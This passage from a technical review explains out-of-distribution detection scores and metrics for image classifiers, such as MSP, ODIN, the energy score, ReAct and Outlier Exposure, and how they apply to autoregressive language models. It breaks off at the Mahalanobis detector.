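# Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classifiers and Its Transfer to Autoregressive Language Models

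## What out-of-distribution detection is and how it is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that are too different from a machine-learning model's training data for the model's output to be trusted. A skin-lesion classifier used in a clinic will eventually receive a photograph of healthy skin or of a condition absent from its training data. An OOD detector scores each incoming image, and the clinic can send images with suspicious scores to a doctor.

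Most models are built on the assumption that the inputs they receive in use come from the same distribution as the training data. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call this the closed-world assumption. They date the term "OOD detection" to 2017, but the problem is older and goes by several names. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace interest in anomaly detection to 1969. Anomaly detection usually treats all normal data as a single group. Open-set recognition is much closer to OOD detection because both require the system to sort familiar inputs into several known classes and reject the rest. According to Yang and colleagues, the two differ mainly in how researchers build their tests.

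### Why a classifier always returns a known class

An image classifier is a pipeline. The input $x$ is an array of pixel values. A deep network turns it into a feature, a vector $h$ of some hundreds or thousands of numbers. The output head, which is the last linear layer, holds one weight vector $w_k$ and one constant $b_k$ for each of the $K$ known classes, and from these it computes a raw number per class, the logit $f_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

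$$p_k = \frac{\exp(f_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(f_j)}$$

The class with the largest $p_k$ is the classifier's answer.

These probabilities sum to one over the known classes, which leaves none for anything else. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs, has ten classes, including airplane, frog and truck. A CIFAR-10 classifier given a picture of an apple will divide all of its probability among those ten classes and return one of them.

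The classifier may also return this label with high confidence. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between logits. With ten classes, if one logit is five units above nine equal ones, its class gets 94% of the probability, whether the nine are at 20 or −20. An apple that fits every class badly can therefore get a confident label if it fits one class slightly less badly than the others. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found that its top class received an average probability of 91%, compared with 86% for real digits that it misclassified.

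Even so, the top probability was usually higher on digits from the training distribution. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this probability, which they called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), as the first baseline score for OOD detection.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the data distribution that the model or detector is meant to handle, and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a different one. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of image detectors, found no formal definition of OOD in earlier work and proposed one. It defines a distribution as OOD if, for any fraction below one, some region contains more than that fraction of its probability and practically none of the ID probability. Pictures of cars are OOD for a dataset of animals because a car image with its label has zero probability under the animal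 distribution. Taken literally, the definition allows almost no overlap between the two distributions. In practice, researchers use a looser standard, taking one dataset as ID and another with no classes in common as OOD.

OOD inputs are called near-OOD if they resemble the ID data and far-OOD if they clearly do not. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues place CIFAR-100, which has a hundred other classes of small photographs, in the near group, and digits, textures and scenes in the far group. Grouping by resemblance did not work for ImageNet-1K because its thousand classes are so varied. They instead grouped its OOD datasets by how difficult they were for existing detectors, so the gap between near and far results on ImageNet is partly a product of the grouping.

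A semantic shift introduces new classes, while a covariate shift changes how familiar ones look. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats these as two independent axes. In its driving examples, a bicycle is a semantic shift for a system without a bicycle category, and familiar road users at night are a covariate shift. Both can degrade the system's performance, but mainstream OOD detection targets only new classes. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry image of a dog as ID because the correct label is still "dog" and a good classifier should predict it.

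That choice depends on what the model is for, and it does not suit every application. Yang and colleagues mention medical imaging, where operators may want predictions only on images just like the training data, and game-playing systems that nobody expects to work in a changed environment. In such cases, covariate shift is a good reason to reject an input.

OOD detection also differs from error detection, which aims to identify the classifier's wrong answers. If a CIFAR-10 classifier labels a picture of a truck "automobile", the input is ID but the answer is wrong. If it labels a picture of a pickup truck "truck", most people would accept the answer. But pickup truck is a CIFAR-100 class that CIFAR-10 lacks, so in a test of CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 the picture counts as OOD and a good detector should flag it. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) shows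 that researchers apply the same performance formula to both tasks and change only which cases are labeled as bad.

A single score can detect both classification errors and OOD inputs tolerably well, which makes the two tasks easier to confuse. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested MSP on a CIFAR-10 classifier with a 5% error rate. It reached an AUROC (the ranking measure defined below) of 0.93 for detecting errors and 0.96 for detecting OOD inputs, which were scenes and random noise. Good results on one task still don't prove that a score will do well on the other.

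### Thresholds and AUROC

An OOD score $S(x)$ is a single number per input. If higher values point to OOD inputs, the decision rule is

$$\text{call } x \text{ OOD if } S(x) \geq \lambda, \text{ and ID otherwise,}$$

where $\lambda$ is a threshold that the operator picks. Some scores run the other way. MSP tends to be higher for ID inputs, and a minus sign turns it round. The rule can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is an ID input that the detector flags, and a miss is an OOD input that it accepts. Moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake for the other.

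The usual summary of that trade is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of ID inputs flagged, as the threshold sweeps over all its values. The area under it has a simpler reading: it is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input,

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(S(x_{\text{OOD}}) > S(x_{\text{ID}})\big).$$

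If three ID inputs have scores 1, 2 and 4, and two OOD inputs have scores 3 and 6, there are six pairs of one ID and one OOD input. The OOD input scores higher in every pair except 3 and 4, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC stays the same if the names of the two groups are swapped and the sign of the score is reversed.

AUROC needs no threshold, which is convenient but also a weakness, because a working detector must have one. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) object that benchmarks in effect allow a separate threshold for each OOD dataset, whereas an operator must choose a single threshold without knowing what inputs will arrive. They tested ODIN, a refinement of MSP, on a CIFAR-10 classifier with the threshold fixed to keep 95% of ID images.

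| OOD dataset | AUROC | OOD images missed |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet (varied objects) | 0.99 | 4.3% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.98 | 11.4% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.90 | 50.9% |

Despite an AUROC of 0.90, the detector missed half of the OOD images. The house numbers are also the images that a person would most easily tell from CIFAR-10.

### Two meanings of FPR95

FPR95 is a detector's false positive rate at the threshold where its true positive rate is 95%. Its meaning depends on whether a paper counts in-distribution or out-of-distribution inputs as positive.

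*Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), which introduced ODIN, counts ID images as positive. Its FPR95 is therefore the share of OOD images accepted as ID when the threshold keeps 95% of ID images. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and cropped Tiny ImageNet images as the OOD data, MSP accepted 34.7% of the OOD images and ODIN accepted 4.3%. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) counts OOD examples as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged as OOD when the threshold catches 95% of OOD images. It reports an average of 34.9% for MSP on CIFAR-10. The two MSP figures are similar, but they measure opposite errors, so the second does not replicate the first.

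| | 95% of ID inputs kept | 95% of OOD inputs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Positive group | ID | OOD |
| What FPR95 counts | OOD inputs accepted | ID inputs flagged |
| Data needed to set the threshold | ID inputs only | Examples of OOD inputs |

The two versions of FPR95 can differ widely for the same detector. Suppose ID scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores follow one with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. A threshold of 1.64 keeps 95% of ID inputs, but 25% of OOD inputs also fall below it. Catching 95% of OOD inputs requires lowering the threshold to −0.29, and 61% of ID inputs lie above that. The detector's FPR95 is therefore 25% or 61%, depending on the definition, while its AUROC is 0.91 in both cases. The two versions would agree if ID and OOD scores had the same spread, but a researcher has no reason to expect that.

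Image papers usually set the threshold to keep 95% of ID inputs, as Liang and colleagues did and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still does. There are prominent exceptions, such as the successor to *OpenOOD* (2022) by Zhang and colleagues, which treats OOD as the positive class although the first version used ID. Text papers also vary. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (2023) reports that ID is usually positive, but *Rainproof* (2022), a study of text generators, treats OOD as positive. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) complain in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* that papers cite one another's results while switching between the two conventions without saying so. They include the positive class in the metric's name, which few other papers do.

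Some papers on text safety set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) build a filter that treats safe prompts as ID and harmful prompts as OOD. Their FPR95 is the share of safe prompts the filter flags when it catches 95% of harmful ones. This measure suits a safety filter, but the threshold depends on the harmful prompts in each benchmark, and an operator has no examples of new attacks in advance. The approach also assumes that harmful prompts look statistically unusual. Ganguly and colleagues argue that adversarial prompts must depart from natural language to work, which is plausible for contrived jailbreaks but less so for a dangerous request in plain English.

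### When OOD inputs are rare

AUROC and FPR95 do not depend on how common OOD inputs are, but the fraction of alarms that are correct does. For example, if 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, a detector that keeps 95% of ID inputs and misses 40% of OOD inputs will catch 60 of the 100 OOD inputs and falsely flag 495 of the 9,900 ID inputs. About 11% of its 555 alarms will be correct.

Catching more OOD inputs would help only a little. If the detector found all 100 at the same threshold, 17% of its alarms would be right, because it would still flag 5% of ID inputs. For half of the alarms to be right with 60 catches, the threshold would have to keep about 99.4% of ID inputs. Under the other convention, a detector with an FPR95 of 40% flags 40% of ID inputs while catching 95% of OOD inputs. It would produce 95 true alarms and 3,960 false ones, so only about 2% of its alarms would be right.

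This tends not to show up in test results, because test sets contain far more OOD data than most deployments will. Hendrycks and colleagues used one OOD example for every five ID examples. At that ratio, 71% of the earlier detector's alarms would be correct, rather than 11%. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical imaging benchmark, makes the same point about clinics, where OOD images are rare.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) does take the ratio into account. It summarises precision, the share of alarms that are correct, over all thresholds. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that a detector that guesses at random has an AUPR about equal to the share of positive examples in the test set. An AUPR measured on one mix of data therefore does not carry over to a clinic with a different mix.

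### Language models as repeated classifiers

Autoregressive language models predict each element of a text from those before it. They read and write tokens, units of text such as words or pieces of words, and the set of all tokens a model can use is its vocabulary $V$, which may hold 100,000 or more. Given an input $x$, such as an article to summarise, the probability of an output $y$ of $T$ tokens is a product:

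$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the output tokens before position $t$. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, describe each factor as a classification over the vocabulary, and the machinery bears them out. The network turns the text so far into a feature vector. The output head holds one weight vector per token and computes one logit per token. The softmax converts these into probabilities. It is the formula of the image classifier, with the $K$ classes replaced by the tokens in $V$, and the model runs it again for every token it writes.

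Older language systems are somewhere between the two. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network to label each word of newspaper text with one of 45 parts of speech, so it also makes a separate classification at every position. MSP distinguished words in tweets from words in newspaper text with an AUROC of 0.80. The AUROC was 0.61 for words in weblogs, which are closer to newspaper prose.

A language model also needs a rule for turning probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the probability of each chosen token is the MSP of that step. Sampled decoding draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different texts, some containing improbable tokens. For their translation model, Ren and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several partial outputs at each step (ten in their case) and finally returns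 the output with the best overall score.

Perplexity condenses the probabilities of a whole sequence into one number:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right).$$

If a model assigns three successive tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if four tokens were equally likely at each step. Low perplexity means the model predicted the text well. Ren and colleagues regard perplexity as the natural counterpart of MSP because both are computed from softmax probabilities.

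Training usually has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict tokens in a large and varied body of text. In fine-tuning, it continues training on a smaller set chosen for a task. The fine-tuning set can define what counts as in-distribution (ID). Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a summariser on BBC news articles and treated those as ID. They used articles from other news publishers as near-OOD data, and forum posts and chat dialogues as far-OOD data. It is harder to say what counts as OOD for a general model trained on much of the web.

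As in the apple and airplane example, the softmax over tokens has no option for "none of these", so the model always produces some token. A language model can write a refusal in ordinary tokens, which an image classifier cannot do, but nothing in the softmax makes it refuse when the input is unfamiliar. Given articles from CNN, the BBC summariser sometimes returned "All images are copyrighted". Each token also becomes part of the input to the next step, so an early error can grow, as Ren and colleagues argue.

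The definition of semantic shift is harder to apply to text. An image from a new class has a label outside the known set, but BBC articles and chat dialogues consist of tokens from the same vocabulary, so neither contains a new label. Researchers have to define OOD text by its source, topic or style instead.

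## Confidence scores from a classifier's outputs

A trained classifier already computes a logit and a probability for every class, and the cheapest OOD scores use nothing else. The oldest is MSP, the probability of the top class:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k.$$

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) requires no computation beyond the classifier's ordinary run, works on any softmax classifier without retraining, and needs only some in-distribution images to set the threshold. Later scores fix particular faults in MSP but are somewhat less convenient.

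### What MSP can and cannot rank

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested MSP on images, text and speech. With a CIFAR-100 classifier, MSP distinguished CIFAR-100 images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 0.91. With a sentiment classifier for film reviews, it distinguished film reviews from product reviews with an AUROC of 0.95. Results varied more on held-out topics. MSP had an AUROC of only 0.75 when a classifier trained on 15 newsgroups was tested with posts from five others, but two similar tests on news stories gave 0.92 and 0.95.

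In the speech experiments, the network labeled each instant of a recording with a speech sound or a "blank" symbol, and at most instants it predicted the blank with high confidence. These easy predictions hid the informative ones, so Hendrycks and Gimpel left the blank's logit out of the softmax. With this change, MSP separated clean recordings from ones with street, car or restaurant noise with AUROCs of 0.98 or more. Its AUROC for separating clean recordings from Chinese speech was 0.85.

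MSP can miss unfamiliar inputs that do not confuse the classifier, as happened with a second speech network. Background noise barely affected this network's accuracy, raising its error rate from 29.7% to 30.4%. Its top probabilities also changed little, so the average AUROC of MSP dropped to 0.80. A small additional network, trained to recognise artificially distorted audio, reached 0.97 on the same recordings.

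The probabilities are also unreliable measures of confidence when taken at face value. A CIFAR-100 classifier with no evidence for any class should give each one 1%, but on random noise it gave its top class 77% on average. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute this to the exponential function in the softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. The digit classifier gave noise an average top probability of 91%, but MSP still ranked noise below real digits with an AUROC of 0.90 because most real digits received even higher probabilities. An operator can use MSP to decide which images to check first, but should not read an MSP of 0.91 as a 91% chance of a correct answer.

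### ODIN: a higher temperature and a small perturbation

ODIN, the method of Liang and colleagues, makes two changes to MSP. It first divides all logits by a number $T$, called the temperature, before applying the softmax:

$$S(x;T) = \max_k \frac{\exp(f_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(f_j/T)}.$$

The benefit is clearest when two known classes look alike. A classifier trained on dogs, cats and trucks might assign logits of (12, 11, 1) to a photograph of a dog, because dogs resemble cats, and (5, 2, 1) to an unfamiliar image. Ordinary MSP is 0.73 for the dog and 0.94 for the unfamiliar image, so it wrongly ranks the unfamiliar image higher. At $T = 10$ the scores are 0.447 and 0.415, and the dog ranks higher.

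Liang and colleagues explain this with an approximation that holds when $T$ is large:

$$S(x;T) \approx \frac{1}{K - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i}\,(f_{\max} - f_i)}.$$

At high temperatures, the score depends on the average gap between the top logit and the others, which is 6 for the dog and 3.5 for the unfamiliar image. At $T = 1$, the gap to the second-highest logit has far more influence than the average gap, and in an ID image the top two logits are often close. In one CIFAR-10 example, a dog's logit for "dog" was close to its logit for "cat" and far from the one for "truck". Temperatures above about 100 brought no further improvement. Salehi and colleagues point out that researchers use much lower temperatures to calibrate probabilities. At ODIN's temperatures, every score is close to $1/K$ and is useful only for ranking.

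ODIN's second change is to the image itself. It moves every pixel by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the top probability:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big).$$

To first order, the perturbation raises $\log S$ by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tended to be larger for ID images, so a perturbation of the same size tends to raise their scores more. The method requires a gradient calculation and a second run of the network for every image.

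ODIN's gains were large but depended on the network. FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted as ID, both here and in the energy score and ReAct results below. With CIFAR-100 as ID and cropped Tiny ImageNet images as OOD, ODIN cut FPR95 from 67.8% to 17.3% on a DenseNet, but only from 66.6% to 43.9% on a Wide ResNet.

ODIN helped very little with new classes from the same source. Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the remaining 20 as OOD data. ODIN lowered the network's FPR95 from 84.1% to 81.1% on those 20 classes, and from 72.9% to 22.7% on cropped Tiny ImageNet images.

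Tuning is the method's other weakness. For each OOD dataset, Liang and colleagues chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$ using 1,000 held-out images from that dataset. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) objects that this produces a different $\varepsilon$ for every OOD dataset, and proposes a search that uses no OOD data. Liang and colleagues report that the choice of tuning images makes little difference. If so, the reported gains are more credible, but anyone using their method still has to find some OOD images.

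### The maximum logit

A simpler remedy for similar classes is to skip the softmax and use the largest logit as the score:

$$S_{\text{ML}}(x) = \max_k f_k.$$

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed the maximum logit as a score for classifiers with hundreds of classes, where MSP works less well because similar classes split the probability. In the example above, the cat class no longer lowers the dog image's score, which is 12, compared with 5 for the unfamiliar image. The maximum logit needs no tuning or additional data and takes no more computation than MSP.

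For a classifier trained on Places365, a dataset with 365 kinds of scene, the average AUROC over five OOD datasets rose from 0.76 with MSP to 0.86 with the maximum logit. Much of the gain came from computer-generated blobs, where the AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.98. On photographs of 69 other kinds of scene, the hardest of the five datasets, it rose only from 0.61 to 0.64. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, whose classes overlap less, the two AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.901 and 0.902.

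The maximum logit also works when an image can have several correct labels. Classifiers for this task score each label separately and have no softmax over classes. On MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with several objects each, the maximum logit reached an AUROC of 0.90. Applying a softmax to the logits to compute MSP instead lowered the AUROC by nearly 0.20.

### The energy score and what the softmax discards

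The energy score uses all the logits:

$$S_{E}(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(f_k).$$

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, took the name from physics, where the negative of such a quantity is a free energy. ID images tend to have low energy and therefore a high energy score. Taking the logarithm of MSP shows how the scores are related:

$$\log S_{\text{MSP}} = f_{\max} - S_E.$$

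Both terms on the right tend to be larger for ID images, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the signal. Here are the scores for three sets of logits, including the two from the ODIN example:

| Logits | MSP | Average gap | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2, 1) | 0.936 | 3.5 | 5 | 5.07 |
| (12, 9, 8) | 0.936 | 3.5 | 12 | 12.07 |
| (12, 11, 1) | 0.731 | 6 | 12 | 12.31 |

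The second set of logits is the first with 7 added to each. This shift doesn't change the softmax output, so both sets have the same MSP, and raising the temperature cannot separate them. Their energy scores, however, differ by 7. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 image and an image of a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

The energy score is never below the maximum logit and exceeds it by at most $\log K$, which is 2.3 for ten classes. When one class has nearly all the probability, the two scores are almost the same.

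It is less obvious why the overall level of the logits should be related to whether an image is familiar, because the usual training loss for an image of class $y$, $-f_y + S_E$, does not change when the same constant is added to every logit. Liu and colleagues argue that training nevertheless lowers the energy of ID images, which means that it raises their energy score $S_E$. A small step of gradient descent on the logits changes $S_E$ in proportion to $p_y - \sum_k p_k^2$, which cannot be negative if the correct class already has the highest probability. This supports their argument for correctly classified training images. But real training changes weights that all images share, so it may also raise the scores of OOD images.

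Liu and colleagues go further and claim that the energy score is provably aligned with the density of the inputs. That claim is too strong for an ordinary classifier, because two networks can give every image the same probabilities, and so have the same loss, while their energy scores differ by any amount, which can vary from image to image. Only experiments can show whether the energy score works on a given network.

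In experiments, the energy score usually detected OOD images better than MSP. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, it reduced FPR95 averaged over six OOD datasets from 51.0% to 33.0%, with no tuning, no OOD data and almost no additional computation. On cropped LSUN scenes, FPR95 fell from 30.8% to 8.3%. However, average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell from 0.885 to 0.852 on textures and from 0.919 to 0.910 on house numbers. On a CIFAR-100 classifier, the energy score still accepted 73.6% of OOD images, compared with 80.4% for MSP.

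Discarding a shift common to all the logits can therefore help. If an unfamiliar texture raises every logit by the same amount, the energy score rises but the MSP does not. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that ID and OOD images often have similar average logits, but OOD images tend to have a lower top logit and higher remaining logits. Those higher remaining logits raise the energy score, which makes OOD images look more like ID images. The paper's score, LogitGap, is the average gap between the top logit and the others, which also largely determines ODIN's score at high temperature.

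### Why confidence can grow far from the training data

An input very different from the training data can produce very large logits. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this leads almost any ReLU network to arbitrarily high confidence. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and many image classifiers use it as their only nonlinear step apart from pooling.

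The proof begins with the fact that each ReLU is either on or off. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, $f(x) = Vx + a$. There are finitely many patterns, and each applies in one convex region of the input space. Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$, so that it moves outwards along a straight line. The line cannot leave a convex region and come back, so beyond some point it stays in one region forever. There the difference between two logits is

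$$f_k(\alpha x) - f_l(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_l)\cdot x + (a_k - a_l),$$

where $v_k$ is the row of $V$ for class $k$. The difference grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and the probability of the leading class approaches 1. The only condition is that no two rows of $V$ are identical, which hardly ever fails in a trained network. With two classes and a gap of $0.1\alpha$, the top probability is 0.73 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha = 100$.

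Raising the temperature divides the logit gap by a fixed number, so softmax confidence reaches the same level farther along the line. Liu and colleagues cite this theorem as a reason to replace softmax confidence, but their energy score has a similar problem. If $v_k \cdot x$ is positive for the leading class, both the maximum logit and the energy score grow without limit along the line, so the input eventually scores as more familiar than any training image.

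Real images have a maximum pixel value, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. To test how much protection this limit gives, Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until a CIFAR-10 classifier was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1. After they forced the pixels back into the valid range, the classifier was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images. The theorem does not explain confident mistakes on ordinary photographs, because a picture of an apple has pixel values much like those of a picture of an airplane.

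Other architectures can avoid high confidence far from the training data. Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks, whose outputs shrink with distance from stored training points, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class to a ReLU classifier and proves that its probability exceeds those of the original classes far from the data. Both methods require a different model, whereas MSP and the energy score work on an existing one.

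### Clipping and scaling activations

Another way to limit the logits of an existing network is to limit the features that produce them. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, examined the features of a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on ImageNet. On ID images the average activation (the value of one feature) was nearly the same for every unit. On OOD images a few units had very high activations. ReAct cuts each activation off at a ceiling $c$ and computes the logits from the result:

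$$\bar{h}_i = \min(h_i, c), \qquad f = W\bar{h} + b.$$

Suppose an ID image has features (0.8, 0.9, 0.7), an OOD image has (0.2, 6, 0.1), and a class's logit is the sum of the features. The logit is 2.4 for the ID image and 6.3 for the OOD image. A ceiling of 1 on each feature lowers the OOD image's logit to 1.3 and leaves the ID image's unchanged. Since ReLU features are never negative, the ceiling keeps every logit within fixed bounds, even on the distant inputs in Hein and colleagues' theorem.

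Sun and colleagues set the ceiling at a percentile of the activations on ID images and applied the energy score. They chose the percentile with the help of noise images. The table gives averages over four OOD datasets:

| Percentile for the ceiling | FPR95 | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 58.4% | 75.1% |
| 99 | 44.6% | 75.1% |
| 95 | 35.4% | 74.8% |
| 90 | 31.4% | 73.8% |
| 80 | 41.5% | 71.9% |
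| 65 | 74.6% | 67.1% |

With the best ceiling on activations, ReAct nearly halved the share of OOD images accepted, but a ceiling that was too low made detection worse than having none. An operator can avoid the loss of accuracy by using the original features to label any image that the detector accepts. This requires one more pass through the output head, and ReAct also needs a sample of ID activations to set the ceiling. ReAct helped much less on CIFAR-10, where FPR95 fell from 35.6% to 32.9%, and on textures with the ImageNet classifier, where it fell from 53.7% to 47.3%.

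Sun and colleagues suspect that the abnormal activations come from batch normalisation, which rescales each unit by its mean and variance on the training data. These statistics do not fit OOD images. When the team recomputed the statistics on a batch of OOD images, the abnormal activations disappeared, and the AUROC on nature photographs rose from 0.90 to 0.996, compared with 0.96 for ReAct. Batch normalisation can't be the whole cause, because networks with other kinds of normalisation showed similar patterns and also benefited from clipping.

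ASH, introduced in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), alters the features more drastically. For each image, it removes a large share of the activations, lightly adjusts the rest and then computes the energy score. It needs no statistics from the training data. The paper reports that ASH detected OOD images better than all competing methods of its time in tests with three ID and ten OOD datasets.

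SCALE, from *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2023), concentrates on the adjustment. It multiplies an image's activations by a factor that depends on the image, and aims to give ID images larger factors than OOD images. If an ID logit of 12 doubles and an OOD logit of 5 grows by half, the gap between them widens from 7 to 16.5. Multiplying all features by the same positive number also preserves the order of the classes, apart from the effect of the constants $b_k$. The paper reports better detection with no loss of ID accuracy, and adds a version for use during training. *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic, 2024) scales the logits instead. It points out that many earlier detectors perform worse when moved to another architecture, and reports strong results for its own method across a variety of architectures.

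These scaling methods use one fixed percentile to decide which activations count as large. *AdaSCALE* (2025) chooses the percentile separately for each image. It changes some pixels slightly, runs the network again and measures how far the strongest activations move. They tend to move more on OOD images. After a correction, AdaSCALE converts the shift into a percentile, so that stable images get stronger scaling. This requires at least one more run of the network per image. The shift was also larger on OOD images in a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks, and AdaSCALE again beat the methods it was compared with.

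Results for AdaSCALE are less uniform in papers on competing methods. *DAVIS* (2026) reports an FPR95 of 40.0% for AdaSCALE on CIFAR-10 with a DenseNet, and 15.0% for its own method combined with another. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, AdaSCALE was ahead by 4.5 points. *Catalyst* (2026) also finds AdaSCALE weak on CIFAR. Both papers promote their own methods, and they are probably not independent checks because they describe AdaSCALE in identical words and share the 40.0% figure.

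### Training with outliers

MSP, ODIN, the maximum logit, the energy score and ReAct all leave the classifier's weights alone. Outlier Exposure, by Hendrycks and colleagues, changes the weights by training on a second dataset of images from outside the known classes. For a classifier the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big].$$

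The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second is smallest when the network gives an outlier $x'$ the same probability for every class, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. After training, MSP serves as the score. The outliers need no labels, but they should not come from the test datasets. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that what the network learns from these outliers carries over to other kinds of OOD data.

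Liu and colleagues compared this approach with several scores on the same Wide ResNet. They used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, as outliers after removing the CIFAR images from it, and fine-tuned for ten passes through the training data. The figures are FPR95, averaged over six OOD datasets:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 51.0% | 80.4% |
| ODIN | 35.7% | 74.6% |
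| Energy score | 33.0% | 73.6% |
| Outlier Exposure | 8.5% | 58.1% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 3.3% | 47.6% |

On both datasets, Outlier Exposure accepted far fewer OOD images than the three scores above it in the table, and the classifier's error rate on CIFAR-10 rose only from 5.16% to 5.32%. On CIFAR-100, a score based on distances between features accepted slightly fewer still, 54.0%, without any fine-tuning of the classifier. Liu and colleagues' variant, in the last row, adds a penalty when an ID image's energy score falls below one margin or an outlier's rises above another. This penalty directly trains the overall level of the logits, which the ordinary loss does not constrain.

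These gains depend on the outliers. A web collection of that size may well contain scenes and textures like those in the test sets, so the OOD images may not have been entirely new to the network. Even so, the CIFAR-100 classifier accepted about half or more of them.

Hein and colleagues trained on artificial noise to avoid needing a collection. Their stronger method, ACET, searches around each noise image for the version on which the classifier is most confident, and trains the classifier to be uncertain there. The search takes 40 steps per noise image, so training requires much more computation. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, ACET raised the median factor needed for 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3, and the AUROC of MSP for house numbers from 0.85 to 0.98. For CIFAR-100 images, which look much more like the training data, the AUROC fell slightly from 0.856 to 0.852.

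## Distance scores from a classifier's features

Logit-based scores use only the output of the classifier's head, which discards part of an image's feature vector. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the head maps 2,048 feature values to 1,000 logits, so the feature vector can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work in which researchers altered images heavily but confined the change in the features to such directions. The altered images looked like nothing in the training data, but the classifier remained confident.

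Distance scores use the feature vector itself. The operator runs the training images through the trained network once and stores a summary of their features, which can be a mean for each class, a subspace, or a list of the training features. The OOD score of a new image is the distance from its feature vector to that summary. Distance scores also work better on the extreme inputs in Hein and colleagues' theorem. Along the line in that theorem, the logits grow without limit, so the features must also grow and move farther from every class mean.

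As in the previous section, FPR95 counts OOD images accepted as ID.

### The Mahalanobis detector

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, store one mean per class and a single covariance matrix for all classes. If training image $i$ has feature $h_i$ and class $y_i$, and class $k$ has $N_k$ of the $N$ images, these are

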